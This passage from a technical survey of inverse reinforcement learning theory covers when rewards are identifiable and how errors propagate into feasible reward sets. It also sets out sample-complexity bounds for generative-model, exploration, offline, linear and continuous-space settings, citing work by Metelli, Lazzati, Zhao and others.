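- All states must be reachable from the starting state in the same number of steps. This is necessary for identification at any horizon.
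- Each sequence of actions gives a list of expected discounted visits to the S states, and these lists must form a matrix of rank S.

The second condition comes from the unknown value function at the last decision, which has S values. For any sequence of actions, the observer can work backwards through the recorded policies and write the value of the starting state in terms of those S unknowns, which gives one linear equation. If the coefficient matrix of these equations has rank S, they determine the unknown values up to a constant, and with them the reward.

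The required horizon can be short. When transitions are deterministic and every other state is at most d steps from the starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough if the agent can stay in the starting state. If it cannot stay there but can return by cycles of lengths R and R′ with no common factor, d + RR′ decisions are enough. In an example by Cao and colleagues with three states and cycles of lengths 2 and 3, this gives 7 decisions. The ring of four fails at every horizon because the counter can never reach an even and an odd square in the same number of steps.

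The observer must know the terminal reward. Otherwise, adding φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) to the reward at every date and φ to the terminal reward would leave the expert's policy unchanged. The reward must also be the same at every date, since a separate reward for each date would need its own unknown value function.

### Systems that barely pass the test

A matrix either has the required rank or does not, but a matrix that almost fails is of little practical use. The observer has to estimate the policies from recordings, and a nearly singular system turns small errors in the probabilities into large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues measure this danger by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second-smallest. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions. The smallest is always zero here because of the constant rewards.)

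In the two-state example, the difference in value between s1 and s0 equals the difference between the two log-odds divided by the difference between the discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds changes the calculated difference in value by 0.025. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes it by 1.

The second pair of discount factors still passes the rank test. But if the observer estimates the first probability as 71.3% instead of 71.1%, the estimated difference in value rises from 1 to about 2, and moving appears to reduce the reward by 0.89 in s0 and raise it by 0.89 in s1. If the observer pools the decisions made in both states, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 5,700 decisions in each environment for the first pair of discount factors and about 9.7 million for the second.

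The second environment can also differ in its transition law:

| Second environment | Rank | Largest singular value divided by second-smallest |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| γ = 0.9, but half of all moves fail | 3 | 51 |
| γ = 0.89 | 3 | 360 |

Errors in the transition law can make the test itself misleading. If actions truly have no effect, estimates of P_a from a finite sample will still differ slightly from one action to another, and the estimated matrix will probably have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, which is the most that the error can stretch any vector. The true matrix is then certain to pass if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one is above

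ε √(2A) max(γ, γ̃).

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, that singular value is 0.326, so the observer can tolerate an ε of up to 0.18. With 0.9 and 0.89, the largest tolerable ε is 0.004. The number of samples needed to reach a given ε grows as 1/ε², so confirming that the reward is identified takes roughly 2,000 times as many samples with the second pair.

Some directions of the reward may be easy to estimate, while the data reveal almost nothing about others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, account for this for finite horizons and rewards that are linear in features. They scale errors in the estimated reward weights by the curvature of the loss function, which shows how strongly a change in each direction affects the fit to the data. An estimate can have a small error by this measure and still be far from the true weights in a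 direction where the loss is almost flat.

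## Estimating the set when any state can be sampled

An optimal expert's behaviour is consistent with a cone of rewards, even if the learner knows the policy and the transition law exactly. With a finite number of samples, the learner can only estimate both, so it gets the cone slightly wrong. In the simplest case, the learner can query a generative model (a simulator) at any state and action, and each query returns a next state and the expert's action. The frequencies of the next states give an estimated transition law P̂, and the expert's recorded actions give an estimated policy π̂_E. Substituting these estimates into the formula for feasible rewards gives an estimated set.

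### Two ways to measure the error

Every reward in the true set F should have a close match in the estimated set F̂, and every reward in F̂ should have a close match in F. Either requirement alone is too easy. The set of all rewards contains a match for everything in F. A set that contains only the zero reward meets the other requirement, because the zero reward is always feasible. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, impose both at once by using the Hausdorff distance:

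max{ sup_{r in F} inf_{r̂ in F̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂ in F̂} inf_{r in F} d(r, r̂) }.

Here d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between the two rewards over all states and actions. We must also limit the rewards' absolute value to R_max. Without this limit, any two different cones would be infinitely far apart, because we could scale up a reward that lies in only one of them and its distance from the other would grow in proportion.

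A learner who wants to use the reward may care more about values. Metelli and colleagues (2021) compare the optimal Q-values that two rewards produce in a target environment with transition law P′ and discount factor γ′, assuming that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible in the target. If the rewards never differ by more than c, the Q-values differ by at most c/(1−γ′), since the difference can recur at every step. At γ′ = 0.9, the error in rewards may therefore have to be below 0.01 to keep the error in Q-values below 0.1.

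Accurate Q-values, on the other hand, guarantee an accurate reward. The reward equals Q⋆(s, a) − γ′ Σ_s′ P′(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′), so an error of ε in the Q-values changes the reward by at most (1 + γ′)ε, which is less than 2ε. Apart from that factor of two, bounding the error in Q-values is stricter than bounding the error in the reward.

The 2021 criterion is also more lenient in that it requires a close match between only two rewards, one from each set, rather than across the whole set at once. The two could be the expert's true reward and the reward an algorithm picked from the estimate.

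### How errors in the data become errors in the reward

The error-propagation theorem of Metelli and colleagues shows how far a feasible reward can be from its nearest match. Take any reward in the true set. By the formula for feasible rewards, it combines a penalty ζ for each action the expert does not play with a shaping term built from V and P. To build a match in the estimated set, keep the same V and ζ, replace P with P̂, and set ζ to zero for every action that the learner believes the expert plays. The result belongs to the estimated set because the formula accepts any V and any non-negative ζ. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

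|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) · 1[π̂_E plays a but π_E does not] + γ | Σ_s′ ( P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ) V(s′) |.

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first term comes only from mistakes about which actions the expert plays, and the second only from errors in P̂.

Suppose that in the two-state example, one attempt in five to leave s0 fails, but the learner estimates one in four. Under the true reward, s0 is worth 8.78 and s1 is worth 10, a difference of 1.22. The true reward for moving in s0 is zero. The matching reward for moving is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1.22 = 0.055, which compensates for the higher estimated chance of failure. If the learner also wrongly believed that the expert sometimes stays in s0, the matching reward for staying would have to be 0.88 higher than the true one, to remove the penalty for staying.

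The error depends on which feasible reward we start from. If we shape the true reward so that s1 is worth 0 and s0 is still worth 8.78, the same mistake about P causes an error of 0.40 instead of 0.055.

Swapping the roles of the two sets gives a bound for the other direction. To match every true reward, the learner needs to see only one of the expert's actions in each state, because the first term vanishes if π̂_E plays only actions that the expert plays. The learner must find all of the expert's actions to match every estimated reward. If the expert is deterministic, one query per state is enough for both, and the remaining error comes only from P̂.

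The match can exceed the limit on rewards even if the original reward respects it. Metelli and colleagues fixed this in 2023 for finite horizons by rescaling the match, and the same fix works here. Suppose R_max = 1 and the match is never more than η from the original. Dividing the match by 1 + η brings it within the limit and keeps it feasible, because the feasible set is a cone. The rescaled match is then at most 2η/(1 + η) from the original.

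### Uniform sampling

The simplest algorithm in the 2021 paper queries every state and action equally often. It assumes a deterministic expert and a known target environment, and proceeds as follows:

1. Query each state and action the same number of times, and update P̂ and π̂_E.
2. For each state and action, calculate C = γ (R_max/(1−γ)) √(2ℓ/N), where N is the number of queries so far and ℓ = log(12SAN²/δ).
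3. Divide the largest C by 1 − γ′ to get a limit on the error in Q-values.
4. Stop if this limit is at most ε. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The formula for C comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N bounded random draws is likely to stray from its mean. Here each draw is the value of a sampled next state, which lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ). Setting the limit in step 3 equal to ε and solving for N gives the number of queries for each state and action. Multiplying by SA gives a total on the order of

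γ² R_max² SA / ( (1−γ′)² (1−γ)² ε² ),

ignoring constants and logarithms. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the size of the values in the source environment, and the factor of 1/(1−γ′) reflects the accumulation of errors in the target. Both are squared because halving the error takes four times as many samples.

With SA = 200, R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and equal discount factors, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁸ queries at γ = 0.9 and 2 × 10¹² at γ = 0.99. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which make the actual number larger. With δ = 0.05, the stopping rule requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ queries at γ = 0.9.

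The increase from 10⁸ to 10¹² queries comes partly from holding ε fixed at 0.1. Values can reach 10 when γ = 0.9, so this error is 1% of the largest possible value. When γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and the same error is only 0.1%. If a 1% error is acceptable in both cases, ε can be 1 at γ = 0.99, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 120 times as many as at γ = 0.9, compared with 12,000 times as many when ε is fixed.

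Planning with a known reward takes fewer samples. Metelli and colleagues note that the best planning algorithms with a generative model need on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, whereas their own bound grows with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ) when the discount factors are equal. Planning analyses usually reach the third power by bounding the variance of the estimated values more carefully. Metelli and colleagues doubt this would work here, because the samples come from the source while the errors accumulate in the target, and because the learner does not know V.

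Hoeffding's inequality also requires V to be fixed independently of the samples. This holds for the expert's true reward, but a reward that the learner picks from the estimated set after seeing the data may have a V that correlates with the errors in P̂. A guarantee for every such choice therefore has to cover the whole set.

### Sampling where it matters

Uniform sampling spends as much on actions that no sensible agent would take in the target as on those it would take all the time. TRAVEL (Transferable Reward Active IRL), also from the 2021 paper, tries to avoid this waste. It needs a rule that picks one reward from the estimated set, and any rule will do. It then repeats these steps until its error limit falls to ε:

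1. Pick a reward from the current estimated set.
2. Find all the policies that are nearly optimal for this reward in the target, judged by the estimates so far. "Nearly" means within four times the current error limit.
3. Add up the uncertainties C along the path of each such policy, with later steps discounted.
4. Divide the next batch of queries among states and actions so that the largest of these totals becomes as small as possible.

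An error in an action's reward matters only if a nearly optimal agent might take that action. As the estimates improve, fewer policies remain nearly optimal, and TRAVEL stops querying the actions that only the discarded policies take.

Its guarantee depends on the gap of each action, which is the amount of value lost by taking the action once in the target before acting optimally. (The gap refers to the reward in the true set closest to the one that TRAVEL picked.) If the error limit was ε₁ before the final batch and ε₂ after it, the number of queries for a state and action is at most the smaller of

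γ²R_max² / ( (1−γ′)² (1−γ)² ε₂² ) and γ²R_max² ε₁² / ( (1−γ)² gap² ε₂² ),

again up to constants and logarithms. The gap helps if it exceeds (1−γ′)ε₁. With γ′ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.2, the threshold is only 0.02, so an action with a gap of 0.9 needs about 2,000 times fewer queries than under uniform sampling. Optimal actions have no gap and save nothing. Large batches also reduce the benefit, because they commit most of the queries before the learner knows which actions are poor, while small batches mean solving the allocation problem many times.

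Metelli and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a chain of six states with ten actions, one of which behaves differently from the other nine. They measured how much value an agent loses in the target by following the recovered reward, averaged over 300 runs. Uniform sampling did better when samples were few, but TRAVEL came close to the optimum with less than half the samples uniform sampling needed. This test suits an adaptive method, because uniform sampling wastes many samples on the nine interchangeable actions.

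### The cost of covering the whole set

Keeping the Hausdorff distance small takes more samples, because the match must be close for every feasible reward, including the one most affected by the errors in P̂. That reward has a high V in the states whose probability the learner overestimated and a low V in those it underestimated, so its error grows with the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. With N samples spread over S next states, this sum is typically about √(S/N), compared with about √(1/N) for the error in the average of one fixed V. Estimating the whole set to the same accuracy therefore takes up to S times as many samples.

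In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this cost. Their theorem applies only to finite horizons, with H steps, no discounting, and rewards that lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. For some problems, any algorithm that achieves a Hausdorff distance of ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs on the order of

H² SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples. If the transition law may also change from step to step, H² becomes H³, because the learner then has H transition laws to estimate. Uniform sampling matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

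Poiani and colleagues carried the argument over to infinite horizons with discounting. Their paper is about learning from several experts, but in the problems behind this bound all the experts behave identically, so the extra ones reveal nothing and the result holds for a single optimal expert. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ( (1−γ)² ε² ).

The exponent of 1/(1−γ) is two, which matches the H² for a transition law that doesn't change over time if we treat 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon.

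### Why fewer samples cannot be enough

The proof combines two families of problems, one for each term in the brackets.

The log(1/δ) term comes from a problem in which the learner has to spot a slightly biased coin. In state s, every action leads with equal probability to one of two absorbing states, s₊ and s₋, where the agent then stays for ever. The expert always plays a₁. In a variant of the problem, one other action a leads to s₊ with probability ½ + b. In the original problem, a reward is feasible only if r(s, a₁) ≥ r(s, a). In the variant, it must satisfy

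r(s, a₁) ≥ r(s, a) + b (γ/(1−γ)) [ r(s₊) − r(s₋) ].

Suppose the reward is 1 in s₋ and 0 in s₊. The variant then allows r(s, a) to exceed r(s, a₁) by bγ/(1−γ), because action a leads to the worse state slightly more often. The original problem does not allow this. The closest reward it does allow makes the two values equal by moving each half of the way towards the other, so the two sets are at least bγ/(2(1−γ)) apart. If this distance is more than 2ε, no estimate can be within ε of both sets, so a successful learner must tell the two problems apart.

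With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the learner has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands on one side 54.4% of the time. It needs at least about 800 queries to be wrong at most 1% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the bias is only 0.4 percentage points and the minimum rises to about 99,000 queries. In general, detecting a bias of b takes on the order of log(1/δ)/b² samples, and b is proportional to ε(1−γ)/γ. Any action in any state could be the biased one, so the learner must repeat the test about SA times.

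For the S term, the expert's action leads to each of many next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of clearly different ways to choose the halves grows exponentially with S, so identifying the right one takes an amount of information proportional to S. One query yields at most order b² information, so each action requires on the order of S/b² queries.

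The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms of anything except 1/δ.

| Source | Horizon | Error measured in | Kind of bound | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Infinite, discounted | Q-values in the target, for one reward from each set | Upper | γ²R_max²SA / ((1−γ′)²(1−γ)²ε²) |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Finite, constant P | Rewards, for the whole set | Lower and upper | H²SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
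| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Finite, changing P | Rewards, for the whole set | Lower and upper | H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Poiani and colleagues, 2024 | Infinite, discounted | Rewards, for the whole set | Lower, and upper if any extra experts are nearly optimal | SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ((1−γ)²ε²) |

For errors measured in rewards, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors, and uniform sampling is about as good as any method in the worst case. For errors measured in Q-values, the bounds in these papers still differ. Since accurate Q-values imply accurate rewards, the lower bound with the second power of 1/(1−γ) also applies to any method that controls Q-value errors across the whole set. The available upper bound requires estimating rewards to within (1−γ′)ε, which leads to the fourth power when the discount factors are equal. None of the three papers proves a lower bound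 for the 2021 criterion, which involves only one reward from each set.

### Restrictions that make the set jump

All these guarantees rely on the feasible set changing gradually with P. Metelli and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can fail if the learner restricts the rewards further, even in ways that are common in practice.

In the first case, the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the expert in state s plays a₁, which leads to s₊ with probability 0.51 and otherwise to s₋, while the other action leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert's choice is optimal only if the reward in s₊ is at least as high as in s₋. If the learner estimates the 0.51 as 0.49, it concludes that the reward in s₋ is at least as high as in s₊. With rewards between −1 and 1, the reward that gives 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋ is then at a distance of 1 from the nearest reward in the estimated set, which gives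 0 in both. The distance would still be 1 if the true probability were 0.501 and the estimate 0.499. The paper's example has two steps, but it also works with an infinite horizon if s₊ and s₋ are absorbing.

If the reward may depend on the action, the learner can compensate for the mistake by assigning a slightly higher reward to a₁ in s. At γ = 0.9, the extra reward is 0.36 for the estimate of 0.49, and 0.036 when the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499. The learner cannot make this correction with a state-only reward, which must be the same for both actions.

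Such mistakes are easy to make, but only between actions with nearly equal effects. After 1,000 queries, the estimate of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a learner who knows that the other action's probability is exactly 0.5 still has about a 26% chance of estimating a₁'s probability to be below 0.5. In the two-state example, staying and moving lead to different states, and a small error in P̂ cannot reverse the ranking of s0 and s1.

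When the horizon is finite, requiring the reward to be the same at every date can make the feasible set jump after a small error in P̂. Suppose there are two decisions. In state s, a plain action gives a reward of 1 and returns to s 50% of the time, while a careful action gives 0.9967 and returns to s 51% of the time. Otherwise, the agent moves to a state with a reward of 0.5. The expert takes the careful action first, because the better chance of staying in s slightly outweighs the lower immediate reward, and the plain action last, when no later rewards remain. If the learner estimates the 51% as 49%, a constant reward can explain this switch only if the other state's reward is at least as high as the plain action's reward in s. The nearest such reward function assigns 0.75 to both, which is 0.25 away from the truth, and a smaller error in P̂ does not remove this distance.

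This jump can occur only if the expert's policy changes from one date to the next, and a stationary expert's policy in an infinite-horizon problem does not. In that problem, the reward has one value for each state-action pair, and optimality imposes one condition per pair. The learner can therefore correct each condition separately, as in the error-propagation theorem, even though the reward is the same at every date.

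The third restriction is a fixed margin, which requires every action to be either as good as the expert's or worse by at least some amount β. Metelli and colleagues describe the estimated set in their example as empty, although constant rewards always meet their definition. A small estimation error can still change the set abruptly. Suppose that in the two-state example one attempt in a thousand to leave s0 fails, but the learner has seen no failures. It considers state-only rewards between 0 and 1 and sets β to 0.9. If moves never failed, the reward of 0 in s0 and 1 in s1 would exactly meet this margin. With the true failure rate, staying in s0 is worse than moving by only 0.8999, so the true set contains only constant rewards, the nearest of which is 0.5 away from this reward. The jump occurs because the learner chose the largest margin that seemed attainable; with β = 0.5, the same error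 would barely change the set.

A margin can still help a learner who wants only one valid reward. Metelli and colleagues report that Komanduru and Honorio's 2019 guarantee for state-only rewards relies on a margin and requires a number of recordings that grows as 1/(β²(1−γ)⁴). The guarantee also assumes that the agent can reach every state in a single step with some minimum probability.

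## Estimating the set by exploration, from recorded data, or in large state spaces

Most learners have no simulator that returns a sample for any state and action they choose. Some can only act in the environment from a fixed starting state, some have only recorded data, and some face too many states to sample each one. Almost all guarantees for these situations apply to finite-horizon problems, where an episode lasts H steps without discounting and the reward may change from step to step.

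### Exploring from a starting state

Lindner and colleagues designed AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning) for a learner who has to reach a state to find out anything about it. The horizon is finite and every episode starts in the same state. The learner chooses the actions and sees where they lead and what the expert would do in each state it visits.

As with a generative model, every reward in the true set must have a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa. Here a match is close if policies optimal for the estimated reward lose at most ε in value under the true reward. This loss is measured only from the starting state, so mistakes about states that are hard to reach matter little.

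A simple version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each step h, state and action, calculate an uncertainty of (H − h) R_max min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), where n is the number of visits so far and ℓ is a logarithmic term.
2. Treat these uncertainties as rewards, and find the policy that collects as much of them as possible in the estimated environment.
3. Follow this policy for a batch of episodes and update the estimates.
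4. Stop when four times the total uncertainty that the policy can collect is at most ε. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Errors in the reward add up along a path, so the largest total uncertainty along any path bounds the error for every policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, the same as their bound for uniform sampling with a generative model. One factor of H comes from letting the reward change from step to step. With a fixed reward, the bound grows as H⁴, which matches the 1/(1−γ)⁴ in the infinite-horizon bound for uniform sampling.

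The full version of AceIRL plans for the uncertainty that will remain after the next batch and ignores policies that the data have already shown to be poor. These changes require a convex optimisation in every round to find the exploration policy. Lindner and colleagues give a second bound for this version, but as stated it never improves on the first. The bound shrinks as the smallest absolute advantage of any action grows, and that minimum is always zero because optimal actions have zero advantage. The evidence in favour of the full version therefore comes from experiments.

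The table gives the average number of samples needed to find a policy that loses less than 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies, with 50 episodes in each batch.

| Method | Access | Four paths | Double chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Generative model | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Random exploration | Episodes | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| AceIRL, simple version | Episodes | 24,180 | 16,240 |
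| AceIRL, full version | Episodes | 10,780 | 11,580 |

The full version beat the other exploration methods here but needed almost six times as many samples as a learner with a simulator. On a small grid, it did no better than random exploration. Larger batches also made it less efficient, and with 200 episodes per batch it needed 16,160 samples on the four paths.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) identifies two weaknesses in the guarantee. First, the confidence limits must hold for every value function V at once, which raises the factor S in the bound to S². A learner with a simulator needs the same extra factor of S to cover the whole set. Second, the criterion is too lenient because it judges a reward only by its optimal policies, so it can miss differences in the values that two rewards give to other policies. Zhao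 and colleagues construct pairs of problems that are at distance 0 by this criterion but at distance 1 when they compare the values of all policies.

### What recordings cannot reveal

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies a learner that has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more, for finite horizons and a deterministic expert. The recordings are of the expert and of a second policy, which takes the expert's actions at least some of the time and may try others.

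The usual feasible set cannot be estimated here, because it requires the expert to be optimal even in states it never visits. Lazzati and colleagues therefore accept any reward under which the expert achieves the highest possible value from the initial state, so behaviour in states the expert never reaches no longer matters.

This removes only part of the problem. To find out whether the expert could do better by deviating, the learner needs to know where the deviation leads. If nobody in the recordings ever takes that action, even an infinite number of recordings won't help. Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two sets that the learner can estimate:

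- The subset contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition law consistent with the data.
- The superset contains the rewards that are feasible under at least one such law.

The true feasible set lies between a subset and a superset that can be learned from the data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no larger subset and no smaller superset can be learned from the same data.

The definitions work the same way with an infinite horizon, so we can apply them to the two-state example. Suppose the learner has recordings only of the expert, who starts in s0, moves to s1 and stays there. The learner has never seen anyone stay in s0 or leave s1, so as far as it knows, either action could lead to either state.

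| Reward | Feasible | In the subset | In the superset |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True reward, but staying in s0 earns 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| In s0, moving earns 9 and staying 5; in s1, moving earns −9 and staying 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Staying earns 1 and moving 0 in both states | No | No | No |

The second reward is excluded from the subset because "stay" might lead from s0 to s1, and then the expert could have earned the 0.5 and still reached s1. The third reward is not feasible, since staying in s0 forever would earn 50, but the learner can't rule it out because "stay" might lead to s1 instead.

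When the data come only from the expert, every reward in the subset gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action could have exactly the same effects as the expert's, and a higher immediate reward would then make it the better choice. Lazzati and colleagues call this "a bitter lesson", because such rewards amount to little more than an incentive to copy the expert.

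Recordings of other actions remove this restriction. If the second policy sometimes stays in s0, the learner discovers that staying leads back to s0, and the subset then includes the reward of 0.5 for staying. A few recordings of someone less skilled can therefore be more useful than many more recordings of the expert.

### Estimating the subset and the superset

IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), the simpler of two algorithms by Lazzati and colleagues, estimates the transition law by counting and applies the two definitions to that estimate. It can test whether any candidate reward belongs to either set, but it cannot list all the rewards in them. To test one, it calculates the highest and lowest Q-values for each action allowed by any transition law consistent with the recorded data, which takes on the order of HS²A operations.

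The number of expert episodes needed does not depend on ε. Since the expert is deterministic, the learner needs only one observation of each state the expert visits. If the rarest of these states appears in 1% of episodes, about 300 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing it. The algorithm estimates the transition law from the second policy's episodes, and the number of these it needs grows as 1/ε².

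The sets IRLO returns may be slightly too large or too small. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, considers every transition law within a margin of error around the estimate. It puts a reward in the subset only if the reward is feasible under all these laws, and excludes a reward from the superset only if it is infeasible under all of them. If there are enough expert recordings to show every state the expert visits, with high probability the estimated subset lies inside the true feasible set and the estimated superset contains it. This holds even if there are too few recordings of the second policy to estimate either set accurately.

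PIRLO lets the learner check a reward from any other source by classifying it as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and more data shrink the undecided group. The extra certainty adds a term that grows as H⁶ to the bound on the number of episodes. Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bounds, so it isn't clear how much of this increase is unavoidable.

### Whether the inverse problem is harder

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the learner knows the reward and uses recorded data to find a good policy. Zhao and colleagues compare this with recovering the rewards, again for finite horizons. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), starts from the formula that turns each choice of V and ζ into a feasible reward. It replaces P in this formula with an estimate and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which is large for actions with few recordings. With high probability,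 the estimated reward r̂ is then no higher than the true reward r for the same V and ζ.

To see why the penalty helps, let π be optimal for r and π̂ optimal for r̂, and suppose the two rewards give π values that differ by at most ε. Then, from the starting state,

V^π(r) ≤ V^π(r̂) + ε ≤ V^π̂(r̂) + ε ≤ V^π̂(r) + ε.

The second step holds because π̂ is optimal for r̂, and the third because r̂ never exceeds r. An agent that optimises the estimated reward in the true environment therefore loses at most ε. Without the penalty, the third step would fail, since r̂ could be far too high for an action with few recordings and lead the agent to take it.

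To estimate the whole set, RLP needs on the order of H⁴S²C/ε² episodes. C measures how poorly the recordings cover the policy whose values the learner must estimate accurately, and it is infinite if that policy does something that never appears in them. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some problems require at least H²SC min(S, A)/ε² episodes.

They conclude that the inverse problem is not much harder than the forward one. The main difference is a factor of S, which comes from covering every V at once. If only 1,000 combinations of V and ζ matter, a factor of about log 1,000, or 7, replaces it. For the whole set, the lower bound shows that the factor of S is unavoidable when there are at least as many actions as states.

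If the learner can explore, Zhao and colleagues first search for a policy that covers everything any policy could reach, and then apply RLP to the data it collects. This takes on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, but they prove this bound only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, ε would have to be below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The bound therefore describes how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero, but doesn't apply at the accuracies anyone would want in practice.

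Lazzati and colleagues object that RLP's rewards make the expert only nearly optimal, and only if the recorded data has sufficient coverage. They point out that a reward that penalizes every deviation from the expert's behaviour makes the expert exactly optimal, and that constructing it requires no knowledge of the environment. But learning anything more than such a penalty still requires good coverage.

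### Too many states to visit

All these bounds grow with the number of states S. In forward reinforcement learning, a common way to avoid this is to assume a linear decision problem, in which the reward and the transition law are linear combinations of d known features of the state and action:

r(s, a) = Σ_i θ_i φ_i(s, a) and P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) μ_i(s′).

The learner then has to estimate quantities linked to d features, however many states there are.

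This is not enough to recover the feasible set. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove for finite horizons that the number of samples of the expert's behaviour must grow in proportion to the number of states S, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask for its action in any state.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 states and two actions, and every state is equally likely to come next whatever the agent does. The reward depends only on the action, so only two numbers are unknown, one for each action. If the expert always takes the first action, a reward is feasible when the first action earns at least as much as the second. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, both actions must earn the same. The learner must check about 950 states to be 95% sure that no such state exists. The example also works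 with an infinite horizon.

The expert's policy causes the difficulty, because the features restrict the environment but not how the expert breaks ties. If the learner already knows the policy, on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration are enough, regardless of the number of states. *Reward Compatibility*, the extended version of this work, proves a similar negative result for imperfect experts and for other ways of approximating large problems.

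### Scoring rewards by the expert's loss

The feasible set changes abruptly in this example because a reward is either in it or not. Lazzati and colleagues instead give each reward a score, which is the expert's loss under that reward:

J⋆(r) − J^E(r),

where J⋆(r) is the highest expected total reward from the start and J^E(r) is what the expert achieves. The feasible set consists of the rewards that score zero, and rewards with low scores are nearly compatible with the behaviour.

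Suppose the first action in the example earns 1 and the second earns 0. If the expert takes the second action in one of the 1,000 states, it loses 0.001 per step, or 0.01 over ten steps. This raises the reward's score only from 0 to 0.01, so missing the exception does little harm.

The learner can estimate J^E(r) by averaging the total candidate reward over recorded episodes. With ten-step episodes and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, about 740 episodes give an estimate within 0.5 of the true value with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. J⋆(r) does not depend on the expert, so the learner can estimate it by exploring the environment.

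CATY-IRL (CompATibility for IRL) uses these scores to classify candidate rewards. For finite horizons, its guarantee requires on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration when the number of states is small, and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² in linear problems. The second bound does not contain S. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the first bound by more than logarithmic factors. They find the same worst-case rate for reward-free exploration, where the learner explores before finding out which reward to optimise.

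A reward can have a low score and still be unsafe to optimise, because scaling a reward down lowers its score in proportion. In the two-state example, a reward of 1 in s0 and 0 in s1 scores 9 if the expert starts in s0, because the expert earns 1 and could have earned 10. If the reward in s0 is reduced to 0.01, the score falls to 0.09, but an agent that optimised this reward would still stay in the wrong state for ever.

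*Reward Compatibility* allows for imperfect experts whose loss lies between two known limits, L and U. A positive L rules out constant rewards, which U alone cannot do. The paper also gives a version for recorded data, CATY-OFF-IRL, which needs more episodes if the data rarely contain some states and actions. This version has no guarantee for linear problems.

### Continuous states and actions

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* works directly with an infinite horizon and discounting. It treats the forward problem as a linear programme over occupancy measures, which also lets it handle experts whose choices depend on the past. With c for the cost and u for a function of the state, the expert is optimal if some u satisfies two conditions:

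- c(s, a) − u(s) + γ E[u(s′)] is at least zero for every state and action.
- The average of this quantity over the expert's occupancy measure is zero.

These conditions restate the earlier formula for feasible rewards. If we write the reward as −c and V as −u, the quantity in the first condition is the penalty ζ, which must be zero wherever the expert goes. With finitely many states and actions, the conditions give the feasible set of Metelli and colleagues.

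In continuous spaces, there are infinitely many unknowns and infinitely many conditions. The paper makes the problem solvable in three steps:

1. Add a linear normalisation constraint to exclude trivial costs.
2. Write c and u as combinations of a finite number of chosen functions, so that only their coefficients are unknown.
3. Draw a finite number of states and actions at random, and impose the first condition only at those points.

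The result is an ordinary linear programme, and the learner never has to solve the forward problem, which takes a lot of computation in continuous spaces. The learner estimates the expert's occupancy measure from recordings but still needs a generative model for the transitions.

The second step can exclude the true cost if the chosen functions cannot represent it. The third leaves conditions unchecked between the sampled points. The paper assumes that costs and transitions change smoothly, so a condition that holds at one point can't be violated by much at nearby points. But covering a space this way takes many points. With ten along each dimension, a problem with six state and action dimensions in total needs a million.

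### Cutting off an infinite horizon

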